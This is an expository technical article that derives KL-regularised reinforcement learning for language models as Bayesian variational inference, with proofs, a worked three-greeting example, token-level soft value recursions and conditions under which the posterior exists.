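# KL-regularised reinforcement learning for language models as variational inference

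## Language models, rewards and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a system so that its behaviour earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. Developers use it to fine-tune language models that have already learned to imitate text. A widely used version maximises the reward minus a penalty that grows as the model becomes more different from what it was before RL. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the method is called KL-regularised RL. Statisticians know the same mathematical problem as variational inference, a way of approximating the result of a Bayesian update. In this interpretation, the original model provides the initial belief and the reward provides the evidence.

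### A language model as a probability distribution

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The probability of a whole output $y$, consisting of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, is the product of these:

$$\pi(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

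If a model gives "Good" a probability of 0.2 as the first token and "morning" a probability of 0.5 after "Good", its output will start with "Good morning" one time in ten. The model usually also receives a prompt, such as a question or an article to summarise, and every probability depends on it. The formulas here omit the prompt because they hold for each prompt separately.

Drawing an output from such a model takes little compute, and so does computing the probability of any particular output, but summing over all possible outputs is infeasible. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens write continuations only 24 tokens long, which still allows more than $10^{112}$ different outputs.

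Pretraining adjusts the model to maximise the probability of a large body of text, predicted one token at a time. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) points out that this trains the model to imitate whatever the text contains, and internet text contains insults, falsehoods and private data. This is the usual reason for a second stage of training with a reward.

In RL, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A language model fits this definition if we count writing a whole output as one action. Training code generally treats each token as an action instead, and the product above relates the two descriptions. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and $\theta$ is its adjustable weights. The reference model $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reward training, and in most set-ups $\pi_\theta$ starts identical to it.

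### Where the reward comes from

The reward $r(y)$ is a single number for a whole output. One way to get it is to ask people. Ziegler and colleagues found early on that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they showed labellers four texts and asked for the best one. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. It gives each text a score, and the predicted probability that a labeller picks text $b$ is

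$$P(b) = \frac{e^{r(y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(y_i)}}$$

With scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, labellers should choose the first text about 61% of the time. Training shifts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices more probable. Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so adding 10 to all four changes nothing. Ziegler and colleagues therefore normalised the scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the original model's outputs. This matters once a penalty is added, because a penalty is large or small only relative to the spread of the rewards. The human choices are noisy. On four-way choices for two of their tasks, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

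Fine-tuning against a reward model of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

The other common source of rewards is an automatic checker. In mathematics, a program typically extracts the final answer from the model's solution, compares it with the known answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). This is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), which Shah and colleagues call the dominant approach to improving reasoning in language models. The formulas below hold for either kind of reward, though some are simpler when the reward is always 0 or 1.

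### The plain objective, and how to measure drift

The obvious thing to maximise is the average reward of the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)]$$

This expression does not account for the original model or for any aspect of text quality that $r$ does not measure, and a policy that produces only the top-scoring output maximises it. The penalty changes this by penalising the policy for moving away from the original model, which requires a measure of distance between distributions.

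For two distributions $q$ and $p$, the KL divergence is the average, over outputs drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. Take a model that can only answer "yes" or "no". The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy says "yes" with probability 0.9. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat,

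$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0) = 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5 \ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1} \approx 0.51$$

So the order matters, and far more at the extremes. If the policy puts all its probability on "yes", the first quantity rises only to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The second becomes infinite, because the reference model still gives half its probability to an answer that the policy never produces. The first quantity becomes infinite if the policy can produce a string to which the reference model gives probability zero. Real language models give nearly every string some tiny probability, so in practice the penalty for such unlikely strings is large but finite.

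The names of the two orders depend on which distribution is the target. The reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \text{target})$, is an average over the policy's outputs, and the forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, is an average over the target's. Naming the target every time avoids ambiguity, since the reference model is not the only possible target.

### The penalised objective

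KL-regularised RL uses the reverse KL to the reference model, with a weight $\beta$, the penalty coefficient:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

In the yes/no case, suppose "yes" gets a reward of 1 and "no" a reward of 0, and set $\beta = 0.5$. A policy identical to the reference scores 0.5, and one that always says "yes" scores $1 - 0.5 \times 0.69 \approx 0.65$. A policy that says "yes" with probability 0.9 scores higher than both, at about 0.72, because raising that probability from 0.9 to 1 would increase the penalty more than the reward. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the objective approaches the expected reward, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, only the penalty matters.

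Because the KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's outputs, the penalty can be folded into the reward. Ziegler and colleagues ran ordinary RL on the modified reward

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

An output that has become eight times as likely as it was under the reference model loses $\beta \ln 8$, which is about 0.2 when $\beta$ is 0.1, or a fifth of a standard deviation on the normalised reward scale. An output that has become less likely gets a bonus. Because the probability of an output is the product of its token probabilities, the log ratio is a sum with one term per token, and most implementations compute it this way. $R$ contains $\pi_\theta$, so the reward for a fixed text changes during training. Ordinary reward functions do not change in this way, which suggests that "reward" may not be the most natural description of the whole expression.

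### Bayes' rule and variational inference

Suppose someone has lost their keys. From experience, they give a prior probability of 60% to the coat, 30% to the kitchen and 10% to the car. They pat down the coat and feel nothing. A quick pat misses keys that are in the coat one time in five, so the likelihood of feeling nothing is 0.2 if the keys are in the coat and 1 otherwise. (The likelihoods need not add up to one, because each belongs to a different hypothesis.) Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood, which gives 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10, and then divides by the total, 0.52, so that the results add up to one. The posterior is 23% coat, 58% kitchen and 19% car. The kitchen is still three times as probable as the car, because feeling nothing was equally likely in either case.

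In symbols, with $h$ for a hypothesis and $e$ for the evidence,

$$p(h \mid e) = \frac{p(h)\, p(e \mid h)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{h'} p(h')\, p(e \mid h')$$

where $Z$ is the normalising constant, 0.52 in the example. Three hypotheses take a minute with a pencil. If the hypotheses are all the texts a language model could write, nobody can compute $Z$ by adding up the terms, and nobody can write the posterior down.

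Variational inference is one standard response. It picks a family of distributions that are easy to work with and searches for the member $q$ that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{posterior})$. The search doesn't require knowing $Z$, because $Z$ adds the same constant to the divergence for every $q$ and so doesn't change which one minimises it. For language models, the family consists of every distribution that the network can represent with some setting of its weights. This divergence compares $q$ with the posterior, whereas the penalty in $J$ compares it with the reference model, which is the prior on the Bayesian reading. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) distinguishes the two divergences, and treating them as the same causes much confusion.

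### Where the objective came from

The KL penalty was first used to make control problems easier to solve, and only later to keep language models' text fluent. Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006) considers a system that moves at random between states and a controller that can freely change the transition probabilities, with a penalty equal to the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled probabilities. Todorov likened this to paying the system to depart from its default behaviour, where the controller sets a price for each possible next state and the divergence is the expected payment. With this penalty, the best control has a closed form, and the equation for the value of each state, which is normally hard to solve, becomes linear after an exponential change of variable.

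Todorov soon noticed that solving his equation amounts to passing messages along a chain, as in inference on a probabilistic model. Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, made the identity explicit for whole trajectories. They showed that the optimal controlled distribution is the uncontrolled one multiplied by the exponential of minus the cost and then normalised. In a toy block-stacking task, exact computation for four blocks on six positions already needed about 15 gigabytes of memory, so they solved larger instances with approximation methods from the statistics of graphical models. The broader idea of treating control as inference is older, and *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* traces it to work by Cooper and by Shachter that replaced the reward with an auxiliary random variable and conditioned on it. By 2020 the approach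 had a tutorial literature, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) cites a 2018 review by Levine as the key reference.

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied KL control to pretrained sequence models. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, then fine-tuned it with rewards for following rules of music theory. They used the same method on text strings that encode molecules. They called the pretrained network the "prior policy" and maximised $\mathbb{E}[r]/c - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0)$, which is $J/\beta$ with $c = \beta$. They argued that neither the rewards nor the data should be fully trusted, because hand-written rewards are incomplete and data have biases. Earlier work had used pretraining only as a starting point and let RL overwrite what the network had learned.

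*Sequence Tutor* also compares the full KL penalty with only one of its two terms. The penalty contributes $\log \pi_0(y)$, which favours outputs that are likely under the pretrained model, and $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$, which favours spreading probability out. If only the first term is added to the reward, the best policy still always produces the same sequence. The second term, an entropy bonus, makes the optimal policy stochastic. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied the same objective to chatbots, with rewards computed from signs such as the sentiment of people's replies and the length of the conversation. They had to learn from a fixed log of past chats, and the penalty also kept the policy close to the kinds of reply in that log.

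Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this work and combined it with a reward model trained on human choices and a 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range of texts where the reward model is valid, and it forms part of the task itself in their style experiments, where labellers judged only style and the penalty was needed to maintain coherence and topic. They fixed $\beta$ in some experiments (0.1 for news summaries, 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts) and in others adjusted it during training to reach a chosen divergence, such as 10 nats for positive sentiment. At 10 nats, an output of the trained model is, as a geometric average, about 22,000 times more likely under that model than under the reference model, or about 1.5 times per token over 24 tokens.

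The same paper gives the formula for the exact optimum, which is proportional to $\pi_0(y)\exp(r(y)/\beta)$. This has the form of a prior times a likelihood, though Ziegler and colleagues did not remark on the Bayesian form. They used the formula only to estimate the ideal policy's score in a test with a known reward. Their trained policies scored well below that estimate after two million samples, but longer training closed most of the gap.

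The recipe became standard with *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on examples of good answers, then trained a reward model, then ran an RL algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with a KL penalty at each token. The reference model was the fine-tuned GPT-3, not the pretrained one, and the stated purpose of the penalty was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Later papers have added other reasons. Shah and colleagues, for example, list drift in the language and the forgetting of earlier skills alongside over-optimisation.

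Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that RLHF was immensely popular, yet "the motivation for KL penalty is not widely understood". Ziegler and colleagues had already offered three reasons for the penalty, and the control theorists had worked out the link to inference more than a decade earlier. But the reasons in the language-model papers are all benefits of staying close to the reference model, and many other penalties would also keep a model close, such as the forward KL or a squared difference between the two models' weights. None of the stated reasons explains why the penalty should be this divergence, in this direction, or what distribution training would produce if it succeeded completely. Korbak and colleagues answered with a derivation. They started with the posterior and looked for the nearest distribution that a language model can represent, measuring nearness as in variational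 inference. This gives the penalty in exactly its usual form, with only $\beta$ left to choose.

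## Deriving the posterior from the penalised reward

The equivalence between penalised reward and Bayesian inference rests on an identity that takes a few lines of algebra to prove. It concerns the penalised objective for any probability distribution $\pi$ over outputs, including distributions that no network could represent:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

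Define a second distribution from the reference model and the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y} \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

This is the formula that Ziegler and colleagues gave for the exact optimum, and $Z$ is its normalising constant. The identity is

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

### The proof

Write both terms of $J$ as one sum over outputs, and take $\beta$ outside:

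$$J(\pi) = \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \left[ \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} \right]$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the bracket collapses into a single logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

By the definition of $\pi^*$, the denominator equals $Z\,\pi^*(y)$:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{Z\, \pi^*(y)}$$

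The factor $Z$ is the same for every output, so $\log Z$ comes out of the sum. The probabilities $\pi(y)$ that multiply it add up to one, which leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

and the remaining sum is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. No step is an approximation, and $\pi$ does not have to be close to $\pi_0$.

The term $\beta \log Z$ does not contain $\pi$, so the only way to raise $J$ is to lower the divergence from $\pi^*$. That divergence cannot fall below zero, because $\log x$ never exceeds $x - 1$ and equals it only at $x = 1$. Setting $x = \pi^*(y)/\pi(y)$ and summing over the outputs that $\pi$ can produce gives

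$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)} \le \sum_y \pi^*(y) - \sum_y \pi(y) \le 0$$

with equality throughout only if $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ agree everywhere. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy when every distribution is allowed, and its score is $\beta \log Z$.

Restricting the allowed distributions, for example to those a particular network can represent, does not change how they rank, so the best one available has the smallest reverse KL to the posterior $\pi^*$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, states both the unrestricted and restricted results, and describes the second as a change from maximising a reward to matching a distribution. The optimum is guaranteed to be unique only in the unrestricted problem. Several settings of a network's weights could tie for the smallest divergence, and that divergence could still be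 large.

For any two policies, the identity also gives

$$J(\pi') - J(\pi) = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

If the objective improves by 0.1 at $\beta = 0.1$, the policy's KL divergence from the posterior has therefore fallen by exactly 1 nat. The unknown $\log Z$ cancels in the difference, so this holds even though nobody can compute the divergence before or after the improvement.

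### Three greetings

Suppose a model that opens an evening email can write only three things. The reference model writes "Hello" with probability 0.6, "Good day" with probability 0.3 and "Good evening" with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Multiplying each probability by its exponentiated reward gives

$$0.6 \times 1 = 0.600, \qquad 0.3 \times 2.718 = 0.815, \qquad 0.1 \times 7.389 = 0.739$$

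These add up to $Z = 2.154$, so $\log Z = 0.77$, and dividing by $Z$ gives a posterior of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. "Good evening" started out one-sixth as likely as "Hello" and ends up slightly more likely.

The table works out $J$ directly from the reward and the penalty, and then again from the identity, for three policies.

| Policy | Average reward | KL to the reference model | $J$ from the definition | KL to the posterior | $J$ from the identity |
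|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The posterior | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| The reference model | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| Always "Good evening" | 2.00 | 2.30 | −0.30 | 1.07 | −0.30 |

(Rounding accounts for the missing hundredth in the first row.) Always writing the best-rewarded greeting scores worse than not training, because the penalty of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ exceeds the reward.

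Suppose, with the same numbers, that the model must always write one fixed greeting. "Hello" scores −0.51, "Good day" −0.20 and "Good evening" −0.30, so "Good day" is the best choice. It is also the most probable greeting under the posterior. This follows from the identity, because a policy that always outputs $y$ has divergence $-\log \pi^*(y)$ from $\pi^*$.

### The constant, and the modified reward

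Korbak and colleagues write the relation as $J(\theta) \propto -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Strictly, this would make $J$ zero at the posterior and negative everywhere else, whereas in the example it is 0.77 at the posterior and 0.50 at the reference model. The relation is affine, meaning a multiple plus a constant. Their argument survives the slip, because a constant doesn't affect which policy comes out best. The gradients, which are what training uses, really are proportional:

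$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = -\beta\, \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The paper has two other slips. Two formulas in its appendix have $a$ where they should have $\pi_0$, and the main text describes minimising a lower bound that training has to maximise.

The paper correctly gives the modified reward, which includes the penalty, as $R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$. A blog version, *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, wrongly puts an expectation sign in front of $r(y)$. This is an error because $R(y)$ is the reward for a single output, and averaging over outputs comes later.

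At the optimum, $R$ is the same for every output. If $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi^*$, then $\log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ is $r(y)/\beta - \log Z$, so $R(y) = \beta \log Z$ for every $y$. "Hello" gets $0 - \ln(0.279/0.6) \approx 0.77$, and "Good evening" gets $2 - \ln(0.343/0.1) \approx 0.77$. All three greetings are equally good once the penalty is included, so moving a little probability from one to another gains nothing. With an ordinary reward that had a single best output, the policy would keep shifting probability towards that output until no other output had any.

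### Why this divergence and this direction

Read in reverse, the proof is the derivation of the penalty by Korbak and colleagues. Variational inference minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \log Z - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the last term is the KL penalty divided by $\beta$.

A different penalty leads to a different optimum. Suppose the penalty were $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, the same divergence in the other direction. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier $\lambda$ to keep the probabilities adding up to one, gives

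$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_0(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

For the three greetings this comes to about 0.27, 0.25 and 0.48. This distribution also favours high rewards and stays near the reference model, so it would serve the practical purposes that developers usually cite. But it is not a Bayesian update with a fixed likelihood for each output. In such an update, the relative odds of two hypotheses do not depend on which other hypotheses are considered. With this alternative penalty, "Good evening" is 1.9 times as likely as "Good day", but the ratio drops to exactly 1 if we remove "Hello" as a possible output and rescale the other two prior probabilities. Under $\pi^*$ the ratio is 0.91 with or without "Hello".

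So the usual penalty is the right one if the goal is a Bayesian update with likelihood $e^{r/\beta}$, but the algebra can't justify that goal.

Any distribution $p$ can be the target if it gives no probability to outputs the reference model can't produce, because setting the reward to $\beta \log (p(y)/\pi_0(y))$ makes the posterior equal to $p$. A researcher can therefore start with a target distribution and treat KL-regularised RL as a procedure for matching it. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse forgetting this way. Their target is a mixture of an old behaviour and a new one, each represented by a Gaussian. They prove that minimising the reverse KL to this mixture recovers the right share of the old behaviour, while forward-KL training on new data alone drives that share to zero. The two objectives differ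 in their targets as well as in the direction of the KL, since only the reverse-KL target includes the old behaviour. When they add old samples to the forward-KL training data, the model retains the old behaviour in the proportion they add.

### The same result as a lower bound

The second derivation starts from an event. Suppose that after the model writes an output $y$, a biased coin decides whether the output counts as "optimal", and the chance of success increases with the reward:

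$$p(O = 1 \mid y) = c\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The variable $O$ is 1 if the output counts as optimal and 0 otherwise. Setting the constant $c$ to $e^{-r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward, keeps the probability that $O = 1$ from exceeding 1. For the three greetings, $c = e^{-2}$ and the probabilities are 0.14, 0.37 and 1.

Now suppose someone reports that the coin came up "optimal" and asks which output the model had written. Bayes' rule gives

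$$p(y \mid O = 1) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, c\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y')\, c\, e^{r(y')/\beta}} = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} = \pi^*(y)$$

The constant $c$ cancels. The denominator in the middle expression, $cZ$, is the overall probability that an output of the reference model counts as optimal, which is 0.29 for the greetings. Statisticians call its logarithm, $\log Z + \log c$, the log evidence. Subtracting $r_{\max}$ from every reward makes $c$ equal to 1, so the log evidence becomes $\log Z$. The shift lowers $J$ by the same amount for every policy and leaves $\pi^*$ unchanged.

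Variational inference works with a lower bound on $\log Z$. To derive it, multiply and divide each term of $Z$ by $\pi(y)$, which turns the sum into an average over the policy's own outputs:

$$\log Z = \log \sum_y \pi(y)\, \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)}$$

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. (The average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.92, while the average of their logarithms is 0.69.) This is Jensen's inequality, and applying it gives

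$$\log Z \ge \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\pi(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \frac{J(\pi)}{\beta}$$

The right-hand side, which is the RL objective divided by $\beta$, is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) for this event. Variational inference maximises the ELBO because it can be estimated from samples of $\pi$ without computing $Z$. The gap between $\log Z$ and $J/\beta$ is exactly $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which follows from the identity but not from Jensen's inequality alone. For the untrained greeting model, the gap is 0.27 nats.

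Korbak and colleagues give this derivation in their appendix, with $\beta = 1$. In their example, the event is easy to interpret because $r(y)$ is the log of the probability that a text $y$ is inoffensive. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, $Z$ is the probability that a random text from the reference model is inoffensive, and the posterior is the distribution of the reference model's texts given that they are inoffensive. When $r$ is a reward model's score, $e^{r/\beta}$ may not have a comparable meaning.

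### Control as inference

The optimality variable comes from control theory. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives a tutorial account of the framework, which goes by the name of control as inference, and Korbak and colleagues present their result as an instance of it. Levine considers an agent that passes through a series of states $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$ in each. Every time step has its own variable $O_t$, with probability $e^{r(s_t, a_t)}$ of being 1. Conditioning on all of them being 1 gives a posterior over whole trajectories $\tau$:

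$$p(\tau \mid O_{1:T} = 1) \propto \left[ p(s_1) \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) \right] \exp\left( \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) \right)$$

The exponential turns a sum of rewards over time into a product of probabilities, so a trajectory's total reward determines its weight. Levine acknowledges that using the exponential may seem arbitrary at first, but justifies it by the posterior it produces. He also divides the reward by a temperature, which plays the same role as $\beta$.

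Levine's version requires rewards of zero or less, because $e^r$ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. He points out that this loses no generality if the rewards have a maximum, since one can subtract it. Readers who find the coin contrived can drop the variable $O$ and attach the factor $e^r$ directly to each state and action as an unnormalised weight, which leads to the same posterior.

Levine's derivation differs from the language-model case mainly in its prior, which treats all actions as equally likely. The resulting objective is the expected reward plus an entropy bonus. He notes that a uniform prior loses no generality, because a non-uniform prior can go into the reward. For a language model, this means adding $\beta \log \pi_0(y)$ to the reward, which together with the entropy bonus makes up the KL penalty. Little in the language-model result is therefore mathematically new. Korbak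 and colleagues' contribution is to treat the pretrained model as a prior worth preserving and to draw conclusions about fine-tuning from that.

*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* describes RL as learning to control an unknown system. It argues that Levine's framing has a simple shortcoming as an account of RL, and proposes a modification based on an algorithm called K-learning. The identity for language models doesn't depend on the outcome of that dispute, because it takes $r$ as a known function and produces a distribution over outputs, without representing uncertainty about the reward.

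### One posterior per prompt

With a prompt $x$, every quantity in the derivation acquires a dependence on it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training averages the objective over a collection of prompts, and applying the identity to each one gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[J_x(\pi)\right] = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log Z(x)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

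The average is highest when each divergence is zero, so the unrestricted optimum is a separate posterior for each prompt. A reply in the comments under *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* similarly describes a conditional policy as a collection of ordinary distributions, one for each state.

Each prompt has its own $Z(x)$, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt doesn't change its posterior. Only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt matter, so a reward model that scores every answer to a cooking question higher than every answer to a tax law question doesn't thereby favour cooking. The mix of prompts doesn't affect the unrestricted optimum either, provided that every prompt has some chance of appearing. But a real network uses one set of weights for all prompts, so a change that brings it closer to one posterior can take it further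 from another. The mix then affects how much each prompt counts.

### From whole outputs to tokens

A language model chooses one token at a time, whereas the posterior so far is a distribution over finished texts. To convert it, let $h$ be the text written so far, and let $W(h)$ be the average exponentiated reward when the reference model finishes that text:

$$W(h) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \mid y \text{ begins with } h\right]$$

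The posterior probability that a text begins with $h$ is the sum of $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ over all such texts, which equals $\pi_0(h)\,W(h)/Z$. Dividing the probability of beginning with $h$ and then the token $v$ by the probability of beginning with $h$ gives the next-token posterior:

$$\pi^*(v \mid h) = \pi_0(v \mid h)\, \frac{W(hv)}{W(h)}$$

The posterior probability of each token is the reference model's probability for that token times the average exponentiated reward that follows if the model writes it, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

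In the greeting example, "Good day" and "Good evening" both begin with "Good", which the reference model writes with probability 0.4. After "Good", it continues with "day" three times out of four. The average exponentiated reward after "Good" is therefore

$$0.75 \times 2.718 + 0.25 \times 7.389 = 3.886$$

and after "Hello" it is 1. The posterior probability of "Good" is $0.4 \times 3.886 / 2.154 = 0.72$, although the word earns no reward itself. After "Good", the probability of "evening" goes from 0.25 to $0.25 \times 7.389/3.886 = 0.48$. The product is 0.34, as before.

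Taking logarithms turns $W$ into a value function, which in RL is a forecast of the reward still to come. With $V(h) = \beta \log W(h)$, the next-token posterior becomes

$$\pi^*(v \mid h) = \pi_0(v \mid h)\, \exp\left( \frac{V(hv) - V(h)}{\beta} \right)$$

and the values obey a recursion that runs backwards from the end of the text:

$$V(h) = \beta \log \sum_v \pi_0(v \mid h)\, e^{V(hv)/\beta}$$

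The recursion starts from $V(y) = r(y)$ for a finished text and ends at $\beta \log Z$ for an empty one. Its values are the backward messages in Levine, with the language model in place of his uniform prior. He calls them "soft" because the recursion resembles taking the maximum over the next action but gives every action some weight. The soft value of "Good" is 1.36, which is between the average reward after it under the reference model (1.25) and the maximum (2). It moves towards the maximum as $\beta$ shrinks and towards the average as $\beta$ grows.

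The log ratio in the penalty is a sum over tokens, so code can subtract the penalty token by token and add the reward at the end. This maximises the same $J$, as long as the return for an early token includes every later penalty in full.

Nobody can compute $V$ exactly for a real model, because it involves an average over every possible continuation. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used a learned substitute in text-based games, where each action is a short phrase such as "go to a room". A fixed language model proposes $k$ actions, a separate network estimates the future reward $Q$ of each, and the agent picks one with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ corresponds to $\beta$. With one proposal, the agent follows the language model. They prove that as $k$ grows, the distribution of its choices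 converges to the model's probability times $e^{Q/\alpha}$, normalised, which is the exact posterior for their $Q$ in each situation. This isn't the same as the posterior over whole games, because they train $Q$ with a standard algorithm that takes the maximum over later actions, so it estimates a different quantity from the soft value.

### When part of the text comes from elsewhere

Levine shows that control and inference match exactly when actions have deterministic outcomes, as appending a token to a text does. The match no longer holds when outcomes are partly random, as when a language model queries a search engine or talks with a person.

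Suppose a model can answer from memory for a guaranteed reward of 1, or run a search that earns a reward of 10 one time in a hundred and nothing otherwise. The reference model does each half the time, and $\beta = 1$. The average reward of searching is 0.1, so memory is the better choice. Conditioning on the event "optimal" gives the search a weight of $0.01 \times e^{10} + 0.99 \approx 221$ and memory a weight of $e \approx 2.7$, so the posterior probability of searching is 99%. Conditioning also raises the probability that the search succeeds, but a model can only control whether it searches. Levine calls the kind of behaviour that results from copying the posterior's choice risk-seeking. A policy that searched 99% of the time would have a penalised reward of −0.52, whereas the best policy searches 29% of the time and has a penalised reward of 0.65.

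His remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and find the distribution closest to the posterior that differs from the prior only in the agent's choices. The recursion for the values then takes an ordinary average over what the environment might do and keeps the soft maximum for the agent's actions. The identity $J = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$ still holds if the distributions cover whole transcripts, including the search results. But $\pi^*$ is no longer among the policies that a model can carry out, however large the network. In the search example, $\log Z$ is 4.7 and no policy gets above 0.65.

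### Conditions

The equivalence holds only when $\beta > 0$. At $\beta = 0$, the formula for $\pi^*$ divides by zero, and $J$ is just the expected reward. If several outputs share the highest reward, as is usual when a checker returns only 0 or 1, every distribution over those outputs is optimal. Dymetman points out that any positive $\beta$ makes the optimal distribution unique.

$Z$ must also be finite. An upper limit on the reward guarantees this, since $Z$ then can't exceed $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$. So does a limit on output length, since the sum then has finitely many terms. Without either, $Z$ can be infinite. Suppose the reference model writes one text of each length $n$, with probability $2^{-n}$, the reward is $n$, and $\beta = 1$. The terms of $Z$ are $(e/2)^n$, which grow without limit, so $Z$ is infinite and there is no posterior. There is no best policy either, because always writing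 the text of length $n$ scores $n - n\ln 2 \approx 0.31n$, which increases with $n$. At $\beta = 2$ the terms shrink geometrically and the posterior exists. Rewards with heavy tails can cause the same failure at every $\beta$.

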